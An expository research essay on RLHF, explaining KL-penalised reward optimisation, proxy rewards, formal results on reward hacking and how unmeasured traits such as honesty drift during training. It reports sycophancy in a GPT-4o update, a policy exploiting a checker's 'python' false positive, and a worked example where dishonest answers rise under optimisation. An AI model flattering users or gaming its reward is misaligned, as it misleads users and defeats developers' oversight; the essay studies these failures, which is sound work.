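# Reward optimisation and drift away from value-aligned regions of a model's parameter space

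## Training a policy against a learned reward, and what drift means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices and gives each output a score, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Researchers first developed the idea on simulated control tasks and applied it to language models around 2019, and it became famous with ChatGPT. Developers now use it as one of several training stages, often alongside training on rewards that a program computes, for example by checking a maths answer.

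Designers want a model to behave well across a huge range of situations, most of which nobody will ever score, but they train it to raise a score that only stands in for good behaviour. Training may therefore change the model in ways the score does not measure, and move it far from the parameter settings at which it behaved as its designers wanted. One way to describe this worry is that the model drifts away from the value-aligned region of its parameter space. That description combines several claims, and it relies on a notion of distance that is harder to define than it seems.

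### From language model to policy

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for each possible output $y$ given any prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy, so a language model is already a policy without modification. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the distribution over continuations from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as its starting policy.

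In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the world changes, and the agent acts again. RLHF mostly drops this loop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) explains that the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole completion counts as a single action and receives one reward, and the completion does not affect which prompt comes next.

The model's weights, often billions of them, determine all these probabilities and are written together as $\theta$. Each setting of the weights is a point in parameter space, and training traces a path through that space. The model at the start of reward optimisation is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It has usually already learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning.

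### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Why comparisons, and not marks out of ten? Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful. To get from choices to scores, developers generally use a model of preference that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each output has a hidden strength $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one output to another depends only on the gap in strength:

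$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two outputs have the same score, the judge picks each one half the time. The judge picks the higher-scoring output 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 95% of the time if the gap is 3. Since the formula uses only the gap, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

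The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the collected comparisons, where $y_c$ is the output people chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in the formula above. The loss is large wherever the rejected output has the higher score, so fitting pushes the two scores apart in the order people chose.

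People's choices are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Random guessing would give 25%. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this noise but does not correct a systematic gap between what people pick and what designers want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned function as a surrogate for the true reward, tacitly assumed to lead to the same best policy. The survey also notes that developers fit the function to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy, which can leave the policy short of the best one. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that high ratings from the same pool of labellers showed that training had fitted the policy to those labellers, but did not show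 that the ratings "capture what we really care about".

The distinction between the proxy reward and the true objective therefore matters throughout this subject. The proxy reward is the number that training maximises, while the true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anything measures it.

### Raising the probability of above-average outputs

With a reward model in hand, the policy writes several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser nudges the weights. The standard nudge is a policy-gradient step:

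$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, A(x,y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes output $y$ more likely. The step size $\alpha$ is small. The advantage $A$ is the output's score minus a baseline, which in simple versions is the average score of outputs to the same prompt. Suppose four answers score 3, 1, 1 and −1. Their average is 1, so their advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The step raises the probability of the answer that scored 3 and lowers that of the answer that scored −1. The two answers that scored 1 contribute nothing to the step, but their probabilities may well change anyway, because the same weights produce all four answers.

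Left to run, such steps would carry the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highest, including text unlike anything people ever compared. So the usual objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the start:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

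Here $D$ is the set of training prompts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Researchers can estimate the divergence by sampling outputs from the current policy, dividing each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An output that has become ten times as likely has a log ratio of about 2.3 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two policies' distributions match.

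The KL divergence between two policies generally changes when they are swapped, so it isn't a true distance. In the direction that RLHF uses, it penalises the trained policy heavily for producing outputs that the reference policy would almost never produce, but only lightly for dropping outputs that the reference policy produces. If the trained policy drops outputs that make up half of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats.

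The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further to increase reward. The objective has an exact solution, which is a reweighted version of the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic. They had not asked the labellers to judge coherence or relevance, so they were already relying on the starting point to supply qualities that the reward did not score.

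Lambert reports that many developers who train reasoning models on program-checked rewards have switched the penalty off. When developers do use it, they average it over the training prompts only, so it doesn't penalise changes that appear only on other prompts.

### Three distances

When somebody says that a model has moved a long way, they could mean the straight-line distance between two settings of its weights. They could also mean the distance between two output distributions, such as the KL divergence on some set of prompts, or the change in behaviours that people care about, such as how often the model lies or refuses a harmful request.

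That last kind of drift has to be measured separately. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured it for opinions. They asked a model 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They define a model's "value" on a topic as the average probability of each stance, and its drift as the difference in those averages between two points in training.

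A toy case shows how badly the three distances can disagree. Take one chatbot as the reference policy and make three altered copies.

In the first copy, the units inside each hidden layer are shuffled, and each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. The copy's weights differ enormously from the original's, but every output probability is exactly the same.

The second copy opens 99% of its answers with "Sure" and 1% with "Certainly", while the original did the reverse. Nothing after the first word changes. The KL divergence between the two is about 4.5 nats on every prompt, but users are no worse off.

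The third copy matches the original on 999 of every 1,000 prompts. On the remaining one, a user wants help hiding a fraud. The original refuses 99% of the time, and the copy helps 99% of the time. If the wording of refusals and of help stays the same, the divergence on that prompt is again 4.5 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.0045. By the KL measure, the copy with the new greeting has moved a thousand times as far as the copy that helps with fraud. If the training prompts include no fraud requests, the measured divergence of the copy that helps with fraud is zero.

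Real networks can also have very different weights but similar outputs. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) trained an image classifier from three random starting points. The three networks started far apart in weights but computed roughly the same function. Early in training, their functions changed in much the same way while their weights moved further apart.

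### The aligned region

Fix a standard of conduct $S$, a range of situations $X$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The aligned region is the set of weight settings whose policy breaks the standard no more often than the tolerance allows, in any of those situations:

$$\big\{\theta : \Pr_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[y \text{ breaks } S\big] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } x \in X\big\}$$

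The range $X$ includes situations that training never scores, so nobody can read the region off the reward.

The value-aligned region depends on the standard used to judge the model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. The updated model was probably inside the region if the standard is user approval, but the same weights were outside it if the standard is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The region depends just as much on the range of situations considered. It will be far larger if it covers only short factual questions than if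 it also covers long conversations with people in distress.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal similarly imagine regions of "alignment" and "covert misalignment" in parameter space. The covert misalignment regions are full of catastrophically misaligned models that do about as well on the training loss as aligned ones. According to their Alignment Drift Hypothesis, enough successive modifications will generally make an aligned system misaligned, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed and unreliable metrics. These modifications include changes to a system's memory as well as reward optimisation. They think the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents, and leave open whether it is true of more powerful ones.

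I would be careless to picture the region as a single patch with a border.

As the shuffled copy shows, every aligned setting of the weights has distant counterparts that behave identically. The aligned region is therefore scattered across parameter space, and how far the weights have moved is weak evidence of whether a policy is still in it. Saying that a policy has drifted away also assumes that the reference policy was in the region, which somebody has to check.

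Drift is a change in an unmeasured trait during reward optimisation, whatever the cause. A trait is unmeasured if it can change while the proxy reward stays the same. Drift is a weaker notion than leaving the value-aligned region, because a policy can drift a good deal and stay inside it.

### Four claims in one

The worry about drift comes apart into four claims, each with its own test:

1. The reward misses traits that matter. To test this, look for outputs that score the same and differ in the trait.
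2. Optimising the reward changes those traits. Measure the trait before and after training, and compare with a run that differs only in the reward.
3. The change is for the worse. This takes a standard, stated in advance.
4. The change is large or hard to undo. This takes a measure of size, and an attempt to reverse the change.

Training against a reward that scored honesty perfectly would still change a model's honesty, which would be the point of using it. A reward can also miss a trait that then hardly changes. In the standard preference data that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stances on contested topics, so the comparisons carried little information about opinions. They found that preference training did little to alter the opinions already in place, though in one comparison, training against a reward model raised the probability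 of a supportive answer on climate change by 20 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, had set those opinions and could do so quickly. One model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of that stage. A large change in a model's values is therefore not by itself evidence that reward optimisation is at fault.

Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, apologised and declined when a user asked how to kill all the Python processes on a server. To explain behaviour like this, Lambert points to the developers' guidelines for their training data and to deployment settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Lambert thinks the common explanation, "too much RLHF", is inaccurate.

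A change can also be persistent but mostly harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words. Developers applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose in nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and was more prone to mention goblins than its predecessor.

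The sycophantic GPT-4o update, by contrast, was harmful but quickly reversed. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from its behavioural tests generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The company finished the rollout on a Friday and began a full rollback the following Monday, which took about a day. The rollback was this fast because OpenAI had kept the old weights, so it doesn't show whether further training could have removed the sycophancy as easily.

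## What a scalar reward leaves unmeasured

OpenAI could have added a sycophancy test to its pre-launch checks on GPT-4o. Putting everything that matters into the reward is harder, because each reply gets a single number, and very different replies can get the same one.

### Outputs with equal reward

If two outputs for the same prompt receive the same reward, they have the same advantage in a policy-gradient step, whatever else differs between them.

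A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 sorts responses into only two groups, and the group with correct answers can include responses with flawed reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that picks the correct option on a multiple-choice physics question about magnets. Its working says that the first pair attract each other, north pole to south, but the picture shows two south poles, which repel. A checker that evaluates only the final answer gives this response full marks. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for such checkers, includes a subset of correct answers with flawed derivations.

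A learned reward model rarely gives two replies exactly the same score. But if replies typically differ by whole points, a trait that changes the score by a hundredth of a point is effectively unscored.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the reply, $r(y) = w \cdot \phi(y)$, where the features are correctness, brevity and candour about uncertainty, and the weights are $w = (2, 1, 0)$. A change $v$ in the features changes the reward by $w \cdot v$. Adding candour leaves the reward unchanged because its weight is zero. But losing one unit of correctness and gaining two of brevity also changes the reward by $2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = 0$, although both features have positive weights. With 100 features, the reward is constant along 99 independent directions.

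Even a perfect scalar reward would give the same score to some replies that differ in brevity and correctness. If the designers really think that two units of brevity make up for one of correctness, the reward loses nothing by scoring a reply that is two units briefer the same as one that is one unit more correct. Equal scores matter only when the replies differ on the true objective, and counting dimensions cannot show whether they do.

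### Four ways a trait can relate to the reward

What happens to an unscored or badly scored trait depends on how it relates to the reward.

| Relation to the reward | Example | Effect of raising the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Code with friendly comments passes its tests as often as code with curt ones | No systematic push in either direction |
| Correlated | Correct answers cite sources more often than wrong ones | The trait moves with the reward, which is selection |
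| Competing for a limited resource | Caveats use up space that rewarded content could fill | The trait falls once the limit binds |
| Scored wrongly | A grader gives marks for invented references | The trait moves in the direction of the error |

Training can change a trait that the reward doesn't measure if the trait is correlated with the reward, even when the reward has no flaw. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 40% of the correct answers cite sources, compared with 20% of the wrong ones. Overall, 30% of answers cite sources. If training raises accuracy to 90% and the citation rate within each group stays the same, the overall rate rises to 38%, even though citations never affected the reward. Training may also change the rates within each group, which is a separate source of drift. More generally, if outputs are reweighted by $e^{\lambda r}$, then as $\lambda$ increases,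 the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with $r$. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies this standard identity to the true objective to show that where its covariance with the proxy is zero or negative, the proxy can rise while the true value stalls or falls.

These relations can change during training. While a reply has room, it can add caveats without cutting useful content, and better replies may even have more of both. Once a reply reaches its length limit, adding caveats means cutting useful content.

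### Omitted attributes and a fixed budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to attributes that a proxy omits when attributes compete for a limited resource. In the model, a state of the world has several attributes, each with a minimum value. A person's utility and the use of the resource both rise continuously with each attribute, so eventually one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The person gives a machine a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one, and the machine keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest value the resource limit allows.

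Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a state, that state has every omitted attribute at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

In a simple example with three attributes, the true utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y} + \sqrt{z}$. No attribute can fall below zero, and their sum cannot exceed 3. The proxy is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, which omits $z$.

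| State $(x, y, z)$ | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 2) | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The first half of the path is an improvement by any standard, because $z$ started with too large a share. The second half more than reverses that improvement, leaving the result worse than at the start.

Whether the person ends up worse off depends on the starting point. If the process had begun at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with half the budget unused, true utility would have started at 2.12. Ending at (1.5, 1.5, 0) would then have left the person better off, even with $z$ driven to zero. The theorem guarantees that the omitted attribute falls to its minimum, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this "may not even be suboptimal".

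Their second theorem, the alarming one, gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. First, the feasible states above any given utility must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns to each attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. Second, the lowest value an omitted attribute can take must be low enough.

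The square-root example cannot show this, because its utility never falls below zero. A second example keeps the same budget but changes the utility to $-e^{-x} - e^{-y} - e^{-z}$ and allows $z$ to fall as far as −10. Moving from (1, 1, 1) to (6.5, 6.5, −10) then improves the proxy from −0.74 to −0.003, while true utility falls from −1.1 to about −22,000. The catastrophe occurs because utility can fall so far as $z$ decreases, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

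Reply length and computation are the obvious candidates for a language model's limited resource. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a finite budget of effort one of their axioms and adapt an economic result that Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991, that workers neglect the tasks their employer can't measure. In their version, the model behaves as if it put a weight $\lambda$ on the evaluation and $1 - \lambda$ on the designers' real objective. They prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than it would under the ideal allocation, and generally gets less.

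With the square-root utility, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a reward that weights $x$ and $y$ correctly, the effort is (1.33, 1.33, 0.33). The omitted attribute gets a third of its ideal share, and true utility is 2.89 instead of 3. This is much milder than the omitted attribute falling to its floor, and the difference comes entirely from assuming that the model has partly taken on the designers' objective.

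Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, but they compare the trained model with an ideal one rather than with the reference policy. A model that went from 0.2 to 0.33 units of $z$ during training would still fall short of the ideal and so satisfy their theorem, even though training had improved it. They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools a model can use, since every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. Coverage then falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. This result relies on another axiom, that a fixed share of those pairs each add a separate quality to check.

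The budget seems to me the part of these models that applies least well to language models. Admitting uncertainty may add a few words to a response, and refusing to help with a fraud adds none. For traits like these, selection and scoring errors seem more likely than a limited budget to cause drift.

### Unhackable proxies

One might hope for a proxy that leaves things out but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

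$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if the proxy never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give the same value to policies that differ in true value.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the robot can pick any set of rooms to clean, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this setting, leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any one of those that remain.

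The safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can randomise. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom ranks the first policy higher, with 1 against 0.9, but the second has the higher true value, with 1.9 against 1.

The main theorem generalises this. If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning that one can adjust the probabilities slightly in every direction and stay inside it, then any unhackable pair of rewards ranks all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards is constant across them. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, so policies with equal reward lie on a plane, and the planes for different reward values are parallel. If the planes for two rewards cross, some change of policy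 raises one reward and lowers the other. If the planes coincide but the rewards increase in opposite directions, every change that raises one lowers the other. The theorem still applies when only policies that score nearly as well as possible on one of the rewards are considered, since that set also contains an open set. With a finite list of policies, by contrast, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

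Language models are stochastic policies, so the theorem suggests that the rewards used in RLHF are hackable, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". The theorem may not apply, because it covers finite environments and policy sets with volume, whereas a network with billions of weights can represent only a small part of all the probability distributions over possible texts. Skalse and colleagues show that sets without volume sometimes admit unhackable proxies and sometimes do not, and I doubt that this exception will help much. More importantly, they say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". It requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and training may never go from one policy to the other. Even a dishwashing robot's failure to solve climate change counts under the definition,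 since a policy that solved it would have low proxy reward and high true reward.

A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is more relevant to drift because it includes the comparison with the starting point that Wang and Huang leave out. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. In the square-root example, the optimum does worse than a starting point of (0.5, 0.5, 2) but no worse than one of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), even though the proxy and the optimum are the same in both cases.

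### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) bring much of this together in the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. The true objective depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses them into a score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same reward. According to the hypothesis, reward hacking results from three forces: this compression, the search pressure of optimisation, and the mutual adaptation of policy and evaluator when developers keep updating both. Training amplifies "survivor features", which are traits such as length and deferential formatting that persist through the compression and raise the score.

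Only some of these claims are proved. Many outputs share a score under practically any reward, including a perfect one. Results from Skalse and colleagues imply that, under their assumptions, an incomplete proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order. The claim that optimisation moves towards the blind spots because high scores are easier to get there is empirical, and it could easily be true of one evaluator and false of another. Mutual adaptation cannot explain anything in a run where the reward model stays fixed. Wang and colleagues define their terms and classify the known failures usefully, but their statement of the hypothesis contains no theorem, and their argument does not establish that reward hacking is an "inevitable consequence" of optimising through a bottleneck.

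Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, builds on the hypothesis and makes the same concession that compression alone doesn't prove hacking must occur, because a single number can preserve exactly the ordering that a task needs. Wahi also distinguishes requirements that the evaluator omits from those it assesses incorrectly. Adding missing criteria to a rubric doesn't correct the grader's errors on criteria it already assesses.

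### Means rewarded as ends

Some scoring errors come from the way people choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) introduces one that more data of the same kind will not fix, using the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may hate them and choose them for her health.

They consider a world with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. If it succeeds, it enters an instrumental state, which gives a reward of $-1$ per step and where it can stay for any number of steps. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ once and sends the agent back to the common state.

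Let $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always moves on to the goal earns an average true reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental state, where it gives 5 instead of −1. Under this proxy, an agent that stays in the instrumental state earns 5 per step, while one that always moves on earns about 1.03. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

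Marklund and colleagues prove that in this world any fixed degree of confusion between a state's reward and its value (what it leads to) produces that worst result if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. They also show that this confusion can arise when people judge a short clip of behaviour partly by the prospects at its end, but the fitting procedure assumes that they judge only the rewards inside the clip. With unlimited comparisons of single steps, the fitted reward then equals the value function plus a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses the wider problem, which is that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even with infinite data.

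Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high at the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to get patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, repeatedly, without ever building up to a cure.

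Their theorem covers only the three-state world, and they admit that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. The theorem also requires an agent that can return to the same rewarding state many times. Most RLHF gives one reward for each complete reply, so the model has no rewarding state to return to. The result is more relevant to agents that collect rewards throughout long tasks.

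### Errors that do no harm

An imperfect reward does not necessarily make a model worse. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is off by the same amount, so the outputs are still ranked correctly. Adding 5 to each of the scores 3, 1, 1 and −1 also raises their average by 5, so the advantages are still 2, 0, 0 and −2. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves the best policy under a KL penalty unchanged.

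Training can tolerate random errors in the reward too. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, regardless of their other features. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still earn more. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that such errors mostly slow learning. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems when the rewards for 40% of training questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. The tolerance varies, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

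A policy can learn to exploit reward errors that depend on something it controls. Gupta and Joshi report a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker with a false positive triggered by the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it because doing so didn't earn enough reward.

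The effect of a proxy's error also depends on how often the starting policy produces the output it overrates. Wahi gives an exact example with five possible outputs and two proxies, each of which overrates one bad output by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first proxy's largest error is on an output that the starting policy produces 0.5% of the time. Optimising this proxy raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 and later lowers it. The second proxy's largest error is on an output that the starting policy produces half the time, and optimising this proxy lowers the true reward from the outset.

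Reward errors can even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre outputs that it produces often, and that underrating those outputs can get it to the good ones sooner. A reward model's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it trains a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly concludes that an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores.

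Shang and colleagues prove their results for a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, though their experiments with language models are consistent with them. They also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly affect training. But the probability threshold in their bound shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee for a short run may not apply to a long one.

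## Where the optimum lies when a penalty ties the policy to its start

The effect of an error in the reward depends on how far optimisation moves the policy from its start. With the KL penalty, the objective normally has a single best policy, given by an exact formula. The formula shows which unmeasured traits would change, and by how much, if training reached this optimum.

### The exact solution

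Take one prompt, and multiply each output's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Dividing by the total, $Z$, makes the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. To see why it gives the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

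$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this into the penalised objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. A policy's divergence from $\pi^*$ is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also shows.

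The result is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution with temperature $\beta$, and through control theory in the 2000s. Researchers who fine-tuned language models largely rediscovered it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Their reading also separates two kinds of failure. The posterior may be the wrong target because the reward is wrong, which more training can't fix. Training may also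 fail to reach the posterior, and more training can help with that unless, for example, no setting of the network's weights represents it.

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain this pattern, but the formula does produce it in one simple case. If the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

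The formula is easiest to use as a statement about odds. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}.$$

If one output's reward is one point higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied at the optimum by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. An output that starts out a million times less likely than another becomes the more likely of the two only if its reward is higher by more than $13.8\beta$.

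### Outputs with equal reward keep their odds

If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their relative odds stay the same however small $\beta$ is. The optimum can therefore change how often a trait occurs only by changing how often the policy produces outputs at each reward level.

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt, two of them dishonest.

| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | $1/\beta = 1$ | $1/\beta = 2$ |
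|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, poor | 0 | 50% | 19.5% | 4.4% |
| Honest, good | 1 | 30% | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| Dishonest, good | 1 | 5% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Dishonest, top-scoring | 2 | 15% | 43.3% | 72.6% |
| **All dishonest answers** | | **20%** | **48.6%** | **75.9%** |
| Average reward | | 0.65 | 1.24 | 1.68 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

The odds between the two answers with a reward of 1 stay at 6 to 1 in every column. The share of dishonest answers nearly quadruples because the top-scoring answer happens to be dishonest. The other dishonest answer becomes rarer.

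The rate of change has a simple form. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$. As $\lambda$ rises, the logarithm of each output's probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The "dishonest, good" answer therefore gains probability until the average passes 1, and then loses it. If $g(y)$ is 1 for outputs that show a trait and 0 for the rest, adding up these changes gives

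$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g, r).$$

Gaikwad applied this identity to the true objective. In the example, the covariance between dishonesty and reward is 0.22 under the reference policy, so dishonesty at first rises by 22 percentage points per unit of $\lambda$. The rate is 32 points at $\lambda = 1$ and 21 at $\lambda = 2$, when few honest answers remain to displace.

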